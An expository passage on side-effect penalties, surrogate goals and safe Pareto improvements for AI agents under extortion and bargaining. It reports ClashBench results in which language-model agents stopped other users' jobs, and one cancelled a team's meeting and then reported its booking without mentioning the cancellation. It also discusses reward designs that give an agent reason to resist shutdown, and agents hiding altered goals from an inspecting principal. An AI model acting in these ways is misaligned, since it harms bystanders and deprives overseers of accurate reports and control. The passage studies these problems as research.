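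Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase remains intact, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem. The designer wants the agent to undo the steps it took to complete the task but leave the task's benefits in place, and no existing baseline distinguishes the two.

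The 2020 paper also defines interference exactly. The added term gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some behaviour earns more from that term than the baseline behaviour (such as doing nothing) does. This is close to the non-interference requirement for surrogate goals. For Alice, the test is whether she would do anything about platinum if she cared only about V and nobody had threatened her.

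For example, an agent that earns reward for being able to complete possible future tasks may fail this test. Suppose the sushi is either on the belt or eaten, and the agent can keep it on the belt indefinitely. Keeping it there leaves both states available, whereas letting the customer eat it permanently rules out the uneaten state. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by blocking the customer if F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁, where F₀ and F₁ are the probabilities of future tasks that require the sushi uneaten and eaten, respectively. At γ = 0.99, the agent blocks the customer unless F₁ is at least 100 times F₀.

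Their solution gives an agent full credit if it can do future tasks as well as it could have by following the baseline. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when the world contains no chance events. In a version of the sushi restaurant where interfering required a detour, an agent without this correction interfered in every episode, while one with it never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the correction reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

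Randomness makes the comparison much harder. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should leave him alone in the 10% of cases where he would knock it over, and still avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do this, the agent would need to know what the visitor was going to do, which it can find out in a simulation but usually not in the real world.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the passenger. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes another loophole. The stepwise penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so the agent can build a second agent and stay idle while the second agent does the work. The first agent may still be penalized for the effects it can foresee when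 it builds the second, but it gets no penalty after that. *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* traces this weakness to the choice of baseline as well as to the measure of change.

Even with a good baseline, the penalty's weight is hard to set. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), how to constrain an agent satisfactorily with a penalty is still an open problem, even if the penalty measures impact correctly.

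### Side effects in language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusting the penalty's weight as failures occur. Most of the recent evidence, however, concerns the original problem of agents damaging things their task didn't mention. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), for instance, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine while working on a cloud-computing task. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects failures reported by users of coding agents, including lost files and 48 cases of financial loss, mostly from agents ordering more computing resources than they needed. These reports are evidence that such damage happens, but they don't measure how often.

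In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this under controlled conditions. They gave agents a task that needed something another running job was already using, such as a graphics processor, a network port or a meeting room. They checked that the task worked when the other job was absent, failed or slowed down when it was present, and worked again once it released the resource. The agents had the permissions needed to stop the other job, but no one had told them whose it was or that they were allowed to stop it.

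In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent finished its task and the other job failed. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in the Claude Code program. Asked to book a room for a client meeting, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free the only suitable room, then reported the booking without mentioning the cancellation. Agents often interfered deliberately, doing so in 68.5% of the runs in which they explicitly recognised the conflict and 36.1% of the others.

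These agents took resources from something their task gave them no reason to protect, much as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. But they took what the task required, so the results aren't evidence of a general drive to accumulate resources. Xie and colleagues also describe the benchmark as a stress test, which doesn't estimate how often such incidents occur in ordinary use.

They then added a sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing processes, which is a side-effect penalty put into words. The share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the other job's expense fell by only about 6 percentage points, to 38.2%. Telling agents that they were allowed to stop other processes raised that share by about the same amount. Neither instruction much changed how often agents noticed the conflict.

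A numerical penalty would need a baseline here too. If the baseline were the starting state, the penalty could give an agent a reason to keep the other job running after it should have finished, as in the sushi problem. *ClashBench* counts only harm to the other job, so an agent that did this could still get a perfect safety score.

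## How others respond and who gains or loses

A side-effect penalty changes what an agent does even if nobody else knows about it, but a surrogate goal helps only if other people learn of it and change their threats. Whether the principal then benefits depends on which threat they make, how often the agent gives in, and what happens when it refuses.

### What a deflected threat still costs

Suppose the agent gives in to a fraction q of threats and concedes something worth R to its principal each time. When it refuses, the threatener carries out his threat with probability e, which lowers U by T. If a surrogate goal leads him to switch to a surrogate threat in a share d of cases, the principal's expected loss per threat is

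qR + (1 − q) · e · (1 − d) · T

Deflection affects only the second term, so the concessions, qR, stay the same. With Alice's earlier figures (q = 0.9, R = 10, e = 1 and T = 100), complete deflection lowers her loss from 19 to 9. An agent gains more from a surrogate goal the more often it refuses, and gains nothing if it always gives in. If Alice gave in only half the time, complete deflection would lower her loss from 55 to 5.

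As long as Alice gives in as often as before, Bob collects the same payments. He also gains a little when she refuses, if making a sphere takes fewer resources than murder and is less likely to put him in prison. So neither of them is worse off if nothing else changes, and most of the theory is about whether that condition holds.

Deflection also works only when the threatener has no separate reason to want the harm. If Bob wanted Alice dead because he would inherit her house, a platinum sphere would be no substitute.

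### Friendly, neutral and hostile goals

A surrogate goal is threatener-neutral if it leaves threats against the agent as attractive as before, threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive, and threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive.

Exact neutrality gives Bob no reason to switch to the surrogate threat, because he does equally well with either threat. The surrogate threat therefore has to be at least slightly better for him, and then he may make threats more often. If Alice loses 9 units per threat instead of 19, she is still better off unless the number of threats more than doubles. An agent that nearly always gives in benefits only if the number of threats rises much less. If Alice gave in 99 times in 100, her loss per threat would fall only from 10.9 to 9.9, and about 10% more threats would cancel the gain.

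A goal is hostile if adopting it makes Alice less willing to pay, whatever Bob threatens. The difficulty of making spheres alone doesn't make a goal hostile, since Bob can still threaten to kill her. If the goal is hostile, Bob has a reason to ignore the change, or to make his threat before she can adopt it. If he keeps threatening to kill her and she refuses more often, she is more likely to die.

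### When the threatener knows his costs and the target doesn't

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threat as a simple game. The target either gives in, which transfers R to the threatener, or refuses, and then the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, which would cause the target a loss of T. If everyone knows the threatener would lose by carrying it out, the threat isn't credible. Threats work because the target can't be sure of this. The threatener might gain from following through, for example because he cares about his reputation. The target gives in if R is less than T times the probability that the threatener would gain. With R at 10 and T at 100, the target gives in if that probability is above 10%.

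Now add a surrogate goal. Let θO be the threatener's payoff from carrying out the original threat and θS his payoff from carrying out the surrogate threat. Only he knows these figures, and he threatens the surrogate if θS is higher. If p is the probability that he ends up carrying out his threat, the target's expected gain is

p · T · P(θS > θO)

But a threatener who loses less by following through can also hold out for more. Baumann estimates this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for how two sides split a gain, which takes into account what each gets if talks fail. The target's expected concession rises by

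α · E[max(θS − θO, 0)] / 2

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

Baumann plots the two quantities separately and in arbitrary units, but Alice's figures allow a direct comparison. With p at 0.1, T at 100 and α at 0.2, her usual concession is about 10 units. The comparison assumes that θO and θS are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 units, and that Alice chooses only how much better the sphere is for Bob on average.

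| Bob's average advantage from the sphere | Chance he threatens the sphere | Harm avoided | Extra concessions | Alice's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 24% | 2.40 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 76% | 7.60 | 1.20 | 6.40 |
| 20 | 92% | 9.21 | 2.05 | 7.16 |
| 30 | 98% | 9.83 | 3.01 | 6.82 |
| 40 | 99.8% | 9.98 | 4.00 | 5.98 |

A goal that is neutral on average deflects only half the threats, because half the time Bob privately finds murder the better option. Alice does best by making the sphere about 20 units more attractive. Beyond that, she gives up more and more to deflect the last few threats. The table leaves out any increase in the number of threats. Such an increase would make a less generous goal better for her.

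Alice's gain depends heavily on the stakes. If Bob carrying out his threat would lower U by only 20 units, her best net gain would be about 0.4. Baumann concludes that in some circumstances no surrogate goal is worth adopting, however friendly or unfriendly it is. With normally distributed payoffs the net gain never disappears, but it can easily be too small to justify the effort. He thinks surrogate goals are still plausibly worthwhile when T is very large, as it would be for the catastrophic threats that worry him most.

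### When the threatener doubts that the target cares

Bob, the threatener, knows that people fear death, but he can only guess how much Alice, his target, minds a sphere. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) examines how this uncertainty affects which threat he makes. Bob estimates how vulnerable Alice is to each threat and picks the threat with the higher expected payoff.

If a threatener's payoff is proportional to the target's vulnerability, only his average estimate of it matters, and the surrogate needs to look only slightly more promising. But avoiding a target who doesn't care may matter much more to him than finding one who cares enormously. Baumann represents this with a payoff of 1 − 1/x, where x is the target's vulnerability. This payoff is very negative when x is near zero and levels off when x is high.

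Suppose Bob knows exactly how much Alice fears death, and his estimate of how much she minds the sphere follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the logarithm of that estimate has a standard deviation of 1, he threatens the sphere only if she seems, on average, more than 2.7 times as vulnerable to it as to death. If the standard deviation is 2, the threshold rises to about 55 times. An agent that made itself look so easy to threaten would lose a lot of bargaining power.

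Uncertainty can also help, because a threatener who likes risk may prefer to target the surrogate even if his average estimate for it is slightly lower. Baumann says he doesn't know whether real threateners have payoffs that create a severe trade-off. He suspects that an agent can raise the average estimate more easily than it can reduce the threatener's uncertainty, which would require proof that it cares about the surrogate.

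### The Demand Game

Baumann's calculations need probabilities that the parties may not have, or may disagree about. Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way to do without these probabilities. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where oil has been found. Each parliament appoints a delegate because it trusts the delegate's judgement more than its own. A delegate can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. In each cell of the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

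| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia yields, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia yields, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other side does, so both raise armies. Each can then either demand or yield, which leaves four possible outcomes. Each country would like to demand while the other yields, but if both demand, they fight a devastating war. Even very capable delegates may fail to settle which country should yield.

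The parliaments can improve on this together. They forbid their delegates to raise an army, and tell them to treat a clash of two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. The delegates now face these payoffs:

| Aliceland's delegate | Bobbesia's delegate demands | Bobbesia's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is the armed game with different labels. Two games are isomorphic if they are the same after relabelling the actions and, where needed, multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them. Changing the payoffs in these ways doesn't affect which choices are good.

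Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that deleting such actions doesn't change how the delegates play. They also assume that the delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. The delegates therefore clash over the desert in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the old one. But a clash of unarmed demands is really worth 1 to each country, not −3. All the other outcomes are worth the same as before, so neither country can lose by the change, which makes it a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

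Each country gains 4 units times the probability of war, and it can see that the change is worthwhile without knowing that probability. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each delegate demands with a probability of 1/4. War then breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. A country that thinks the probability of war is 1/2 would expect to gain 2. The dislike of an unarmed clash works like a surrogate goal that both sides adopt. As with Alice's payments to Bob, a country whose delegate yields still loses the desert.

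Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if Bobbesia's delegate went unarmed regardless, Aliceland could send an army and get a payoff of 5. Each can use a contract under which its delegate plays the unarmed game if the other side's contract is analogous, and otherwise demands with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such contracts can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium, as long as the delegates' default play would give each side at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to minimise its payoff.

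The assumption that people play isomorphic games alike is questionable. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that names and context often help people coordinate, and relabelling changes both. A delegate might also find it easier to be stubborn when no soldiers will die, even if his pay is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any relevant context belongs in the description of the game.

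Requiring an agreement to be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can also rule out deals that both players expect to benefit from. Suppose that by default each player has an equal chance of winning 4 while the other gets 0, and that they could instead agree to take 3 each. Both expect 2 by default, so both would accept. But the agreement isn't an SPI, because whoever would have won 4 gets only 3. Players who could agree on the odds would do better here if they didn't limit themselves to SPIs.

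*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to an outsider who decides which game a group will play. For example, a regulator could sometimes tell that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how people would behave under either.

### When only one side changes

Alice adopts her surrogate goal without Bob's agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a version for this case, in which two robots share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from the shared supply or refrain, and robot 2 can guard the supply or leave it open. Each robot also chooses between two projects. By default, robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards. Robot 1 then earns 2 and robot 2 earns 4 if both choose project 1. These payoffs are reversed if both choose project 2, and each robot earns 1 if they choose different projects.

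Robot 1's owner now orders it never to steal, and to value each combination of projects exactly as it would have while stealing. Robot 2 no longer needs to guard anything, and its owner gains without making any change. The robots still disagree over projects as before, but they now earn 3 and 5 on project 1, 5 and 3 on project 2, and at least 2 each if they choose different projects.

But an owner who can commit alone could be greedier and order her robot to refrain and work only on project 2, which would earn her 5 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that this works badly against people who resist bullying on principle or to gain a reputation for doing so. Such people have little reason to resist an SPI, because it leaves them no worse off.

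### The caravan owner's temptation

Once Bob threatens only spheres, refusing him does no harm by Alice's original standards, whereas paying him nine times in ten costs her an average of 9 units per threat. A principal who gives an agent a surrogate goal without holding that goal too might well be tempted to refuse every time, but the later Alice isn't, because she really does dread the sphere.

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík illustrates an objection to surrogate goals with bandits who rob caravans at gunpoint, an example cited in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda. A caravan owner announces that his guards will treat toy guns like real ones. They will surrender just as often, and a guard hit by a foam dart will lie down and play dead until the robbery is over. The bandits switch to toy guns, which are cheaper. The owner then has an incentive to tell his guards to resist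 every time, since nobody gets hurt, and owners who do so will outcompete those who don't. Bandits who expect this will keep using real guns, and the guards who resist them will get shot.

Oesterheld agrees that the owner must keep his other decisions as they would have been, and must be able to show that he has, but doesn't think this is so unrealistic. An agent that rewrites its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new ones. Two people in a dispute could also send lawyers, each paid by contract according to the payoffs of the harmless game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the surrogate, and a client may even beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason not to listen. The client could still cheat by hiring a more aggressive lawyer than usual.

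Another reply to Kovařík is that giving in to this temptation is a mistake, and that people should build agents that don't make it. An owner could become known for keeping his word about toy guns. Bandits would then use toys against his caravans and real guns against everyone else's, and he would outcompete the other owners.

Kovařík answers that bandits can see whether a caravan accepts toy guns, but not whether it resists more than it would have if nobody had thought of the arrangement. This seems right for a company that sends out agents year after year and keeps adjusting how tough they are. The argument is much weaker for a single agent that makes all its own decisions after the change, or for a one-off dispute with an enforceable contract.

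In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study a setting where players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default and commit to act on that basis, which would make this problem smaller. A default is easier to reveal if it is already written down, for example as a computer program, than if it exists only in the owner's head.

### Two tests for unchanged bargaining

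The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda defines two conditions to address the worry that an agent will make tougher demands. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

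In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. The agent therefore satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Once the demand is fixed, the counterpart loses nothing by taking part, but the agent has already demanded more because conflict might be harmless.

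For Alice, participation independence means refusing Bob as often when he threatens the sphere as when he threatens to kill her. She could meet this condition and still refuse all threats more often than she used to, because she expected threats only against the sphere. Suppose she now pays half the time instead of nine times in ten, and someone who has never heard of the sphere threatens to kill her. Her expected loss is 55 units, compared with 19 if she had never adopted the surrogate goal.

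Researchers don't yet agree on whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, it matters whether the surrogate goal is adopted before or after the demands are set. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal first stands to lose from threats against the surrogate, so it has a reason to moderate its demands. A principal who sets the demands first, knowing that later threats will be harmless, lacks that reason.

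### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that remains even if nobody cheats. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains it, an SPI guarantees that every player does at least as well as under the default it replaces, but not that they do as well as under some third plan.

In the Demand Game, Aliceland's parliament could publicly order its delegate to demand the desert with an army, no matter what. If Bobbesia believed this and yielded, Aliceland would get 2. With the SPI it might get 2, 1 or 0. Bobbesia can reason the same way, and if both give the order they go to war. But the proof that the SPI beats delegating the original game gives neither parliament a reason to compare those two plans in the first place.

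One response Oesterheld discusses is for the agent to decide whether to adopt the surrogate goal before it considers any other commitments. If adopting the goal wouldn't change those commitments, the agent is better off adopting it, because conflict would then do less damage. The response works only under that condition, and the answer to Kovařík depends on much the same one.

A more ambitious response is to find a change that improves any plan at all, including the order to demand with an army.

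### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to do this for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The principals get 3 and 1 if the assistants agree on slot 1, 1 and 3 for slot 2, and 1 each for slot 3. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant might insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to back down.

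The remedy is for a player to add a clause to the program they would otherwise use. The amended program works out what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both players' programs have a clause naming the same better outcome, they choose that outcome. Otherwise, they act as before. Two stubborn assistants whose clauses both name slot 3 would hold the meeting in that slot. Two countries on the brink of war could hold a lottery for the territory that gives each the same chance of getting it as it had of winning the war.

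Such a clause leaves nobody worse off if both sides use it, but a player might fear that showing willingness to compromise will invite tougher treatment. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that each player is certain the other won't punish the clause, meaning that when no compromise results, the other program responds exactly as it would have to the same program without the clause. Under this assumption, no player expects to lose by adding a clause. If players also add one whenever they expect it to make no difference, they always use renegotiation.

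### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

Players may still disagree about which compromise to name. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Suppose the delegates in the Demand Game have another unarmed way to demand the desert, and Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully if both choose it. Aliceland would prefer an SPI that replaces war with this outcome, but Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI.

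Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In games like this one, every such SPI prevents the war, so even the more accommodating country gains. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI may also be the obvious choice. But a country that always accepts the other's proposal gives up its share of the extra gains, so both may refuse to accept.

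DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists a set of acceptable compromises instead of naming just one, and the set can depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if nobody can improve on it without hurting somebody else. A player can safely add compromises that raise the other side's payoff to the lowest it gets in any efficient outcome, but no further. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each player. The other side then has nothing to gain by bargaining harder in the hope of such a compromise, since it could have had as much by conceding completely.

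Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that both players are willing to add these compromises, so each gets at least the minimum. They also prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general. The two assistants can therefore count on a meeting worth at least 1 to each principal, though it may not be worth more.

The guarantee's value depends on how bad complete surrender is. In the full Demand Game it is worth nothing, because an unarmed country facing an army gets −5, which is worse than the −3 from war, and that outcome is efficient. If both countries first rule out being unarmed, the minimum rises to 0 and the guarantee prevents the war payoff.

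The theorems assume that players commit at the same time and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, lists several weak points. Players may judge each other by crude signs, such as whether the other uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against anyone who does. One published algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation, though this looks straightforward to fix. According to the Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, letting players read each other's code could even make matters worse, because it makes aggressive commitments more believable and so more tempting.

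### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often SPIs are available. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, drawing each payoff independently from between 0 and 1, and searched each game for several kinds of SPI.

Some of these kinds use a token game, in which the players make their choices on paper and commit in advance to an outcome for each combination of choices. In others, the players give their delegates different goals, as the two parliaments did. The table shows the percentage of games with an SPI, and whether the players would agree on which SPI to use.

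| What the players can commit to | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both prefer the same SPI | They prefer different SPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| New goals and payments to each other | 12.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| A token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| A token game and destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
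| A token game and payments to each other | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Giving delegates new goals, the method closest to surrogate goals, works in only 6.4% of the games. It rarely causes disagreement, since the players prefer the same SPI in almost all of those cases. Token games with payments work far more often, but in 71% of the cases where they work, only one player can gain. The other loses nothing by agreeing, but may well ask for a share. The calculation assumes that players can pay each other any amount without loss.

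These figures depend partly on which actions the players can rule out beforehand. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that are always worse than some random mixture of other actions, the share rose from 6.4% to 8.5% for new goals and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments.

The 6.4% result suggests that SPIs aren't a general solution to coordination failures, but it isn't the chance that a surrogate goal would help in a real conflict. A random game contains a harmless substitute for a terrible outcome only by luck. Extortion and war nearly always include an outcome that is terrible for one or both sides, and a designer can often invent a substitute for it, such as a sphere or a clash of unarmed demands.

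Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found a method that brings in an outsider and works in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary. In their version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if they crash, each gets −9. The drivers agree to play the game on paper and to both swerve in reality, whatever the paper outcome. They then settle up so that each ends with his payoff from the paper game. If they crash on paper, 24 units are left over, because swerving earned them 6 in total and their paper payoffs total −18.

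Before playing, they sell the right to any such surplus to an outsider. If he expects each driver to stay on course one time in six, he puts the probability of a crash on paper at 1/36 and will pay up to 2/3 of a unit. The drivers split this payment, so they gain however the game turns out, and their incentives on paper are the same as they would be on the road. The outsider is making an ordinary bet and loses his money if the drivers don't crash on paper.

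## Whether the agent keeps, drops or multiplies the added goal

So far, Alice has kept the surrogate goal she adopted. But an agent that can rewrite its goals once can usually do so again, and it has a reason to if one of them attracts threats.

### Why agents usually keep their goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to value burning books, it would spend its future working against everything it now wants, so it has good reason to guard its goals.

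Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that every optimal agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees how those changes will affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its present goals. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. An agent that foresees the effect and uses its present goals leaves the function alone, because its future self would play worse chess. An agent that judges the future by the goals it will have at that time makes the change at once, and one that ignores the effect on its later behaviour is indifferent.

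Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because by the time it fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has that goal. A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue but will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. According to the critic, she is irrational if she declines to press it, because she still wants a blue wall when she makes that choice. That seems right for an expected-utility maximiser, which compares futures by the utility function it has when it chooses.

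In their proof about the chess player, Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This assumption matters more here because it doesn't hold for Alice. Bob decides what to threaten after finding out what she cares about.

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with pointing out this kind of exception. An agent might add a desire to take revenge even when this leaves it worse off, and reveal that desire to deter attackers. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) list three conditions that probably cover most such cases: the agent expects that changing its goals will help achieve its old ones, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. Alice met all three when she adopted her dislike of platinum spheres. But she now judges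 further changes partly by that dislike, and the same conditions may give her reason to drop it.

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. An agent that wants only paperclips is stable, because it would build only other paperclip maximisers. An agent that settles for good enough results isn't stable, because it might build either another agent like itself or a maximiser.

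### The deletion argument

Yudkowsky concluded that his own term W, about a piece of paper, would make the AI unstable. His argument has four steps:

1. The AI considers the piece of paper the worst thing that could happen.
2. Nobody would make the paper if the AI's utility function didn't single it out.
3. If the AI's successor lacks W, the paper will therefore almost certainly never exist.
4. The AI prefers that future by its present goals, which include W, so it leaves W out of its successor.

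Deleting W is the most effective way to prevent the paper. Alice couldn't protect her life in the same way. If she stopped caring about death, Bob would have no reason to threaten her with it, but she would also stop looking before she crossed the road. A surrogate goal ideally gives an agent nothing to do when nobody is making threats, so the agent can keep the goal without interfering with its other goals, but it also gives up nothing by deleting it.

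The argument leaves out the extortionist's response. Suppose Alice deletes her surrogate goal, V, and Bob goes back to threatening to kill her. In the earlier figures, where she refuses one threat in ten, she loses 19 units whether he threatens her life or targets V, judged by the standards she has before the deletion. If V is exactly threatener-neutral, she gains nothing by deleting it.

But Bob switches to the sphere only if it suits him slightly better, and he may then make more threats. If he makes 5% more, Alice would lose 19.95 units by her own standards if she kept V, compared with 19 if she deleted it. She would delete V to save 0.95 units, and her principal's expected loss would rise from 9.45 to 19.

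The incentive is much stronger for Yudkowsky's W, because the AI rates the paper as worse than anything W protects. If Alice rated a sphere at 200 and still refused one time in ten, she would lose an average of 29 units per sphere threat, and she would gain 10 by returning to death threats. A designer can therefore weaken the incentive by making the surrogate only slightly worse than the original, which is how the Center on Long-Term Risk describes surrogate goals.

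Alice also has to make sure that Bob hears about the deletion. Otherwise he will keep threatening to make spheres. Her future self won't mind spheres, so she will refuse his demands, and he will make the spheres that Alice now dreads.

### An event that would happen anyway

Yudkowsky's amended W concerns an event that would eventually happen unless someone prevented it. A successor without W would let it happen, so the AI now has a reason to keep W.

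Suppose the agent would give up 1,000 units to avert the event, which is certain to happen unless somebody installs a lock for 2 units. Suppose also that, by its own standards, the agent will lose 30 units to threats if it keeps W and 20 if it doesn't. Its total loss is 32 units if it keeps W and 1,020 if it drops it, so it keeps W. In exchange for this stability, the principal loses the effort spent on prevention, which is why the weight of W matters so much in this version.

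The amendment has a loophole, because the agent could install the lock first and then delete W, at a total cost of 22. To prevent this, the designer would have to choose an event that takes continuing attention to prevent, and even then the agent might leave the prevention to a simple machine that nobody can extort. Another problem arises if W treats a single occurrence as the whole disaster. Once the event has happened, an extortionist can't use a repeat of it as a threat, so he goes back to threatening what people care about.

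### Hiding the goal

Alice can avoid sphere threats by keeping her goals secret, without changing them. Baumann points out that she has strong incentives to do this as soon as she has adopted V, since anyone who learns of V may use it against her.

If Bob would otherwise threaten to kill her, Alice gains the same 0.95 units by hiding V as by deleting it. She gains more if many people would never commit murder but would be willing to cast some platinum. Her principal loses as much protection as if she had deleted V, because Bob threatens what he believes she cares about. Hiding V can also waste more resources. Deleting it ends her spending on it, but if she only hides it, she may still pay people to watch the platinum market, and must do so secretly. A principal who inspected her goals would find V intact and might conclude that all was well.

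Baumann suggests that Alice tell others about the change before she makes it, when she doesn't yet mind spheres and has no reason to hide it. Designers could also give an AI system its surrogate goal from the start and let others inspect it, or a threatener might run an accurate simulation of the system to learn what it cares about. These measures work best if they leave a record that future threateners can check, because Alice won't want to tell them once she has the new goal.

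### Surrogates for surrogates

Alice could also protect herself against sphere threats the way she did against death threats. She might come to dread a copper cube of some exact size, so that Bob threatens to make the cube instead. Baumann recognises this possibility, and a participant in an online discussion recalled that Oesterheld had also worried about an infinite series of surrogates, each protecting the one before.

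The table compares Alice's options for each death threat that Bob would have made if she had never changed her goals. It assumes that each new surrogate leads him to make 5% more threats.

| What Alice does | Her expected loss by her present goals | Her principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps V openly | 19.95 | 9.45 |
| Deletes V openly | 19 | 19 |
| Hides V | 19 | 19 |
| Adds a second surrogate | 9.92 | 9.92 |

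Alice's strongest temptation by far is to add a second surrogate. Doing so roughly halves her expected loss, because she does not yet care about copper cubes. Once she has made the change, she dreads the cube too, and has the same reason to adopt a third surrogate. The resources required are unlikely to stop her on their own, because if the first surrogate was worth adopting and publicising, the second probably will be too.

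The second surrogate does the principal little harm, since a cube is as harmless as a sphere. But the extra threats raise the principal's expected loss to 14.7 units with ten surrogates and to 19.6 with sixteen, which is worse than having none. Alice also has more to prevent. If each of ten surrogates has an expected loss of 10 when ignored, and prevention is steady, she spends about 35 of her 100 units on them. Bob may also lose track of what she currently dreads and go back to threatening her life.

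### Making the agent value its new goals

Baumann suggests that an agent commit to making no further changes to its goals so that it does not remove or replace its surrogate goal, perhaps by caring intrinsically about keeping its modified utility function. This commitment is stable by the agent's own standards, because deleting that concern would violate it.

Alice's concern for keeping her goals has to outweigh what she would gain by changing them. She gains about 10 units per threat by adding a second surrogate, so if she expects 100 threats, she must value keeping her goals at more than 1,000 units. She would then also reject any other revision of her goals worth less than that. Baumann acknowledges that this is a drawback, as Johannes Treutlein pointed out to him, because there may be good reasons to change one's utility function that nobody has discovered yet. He also says it isn't clear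 how to implement such a commitment.

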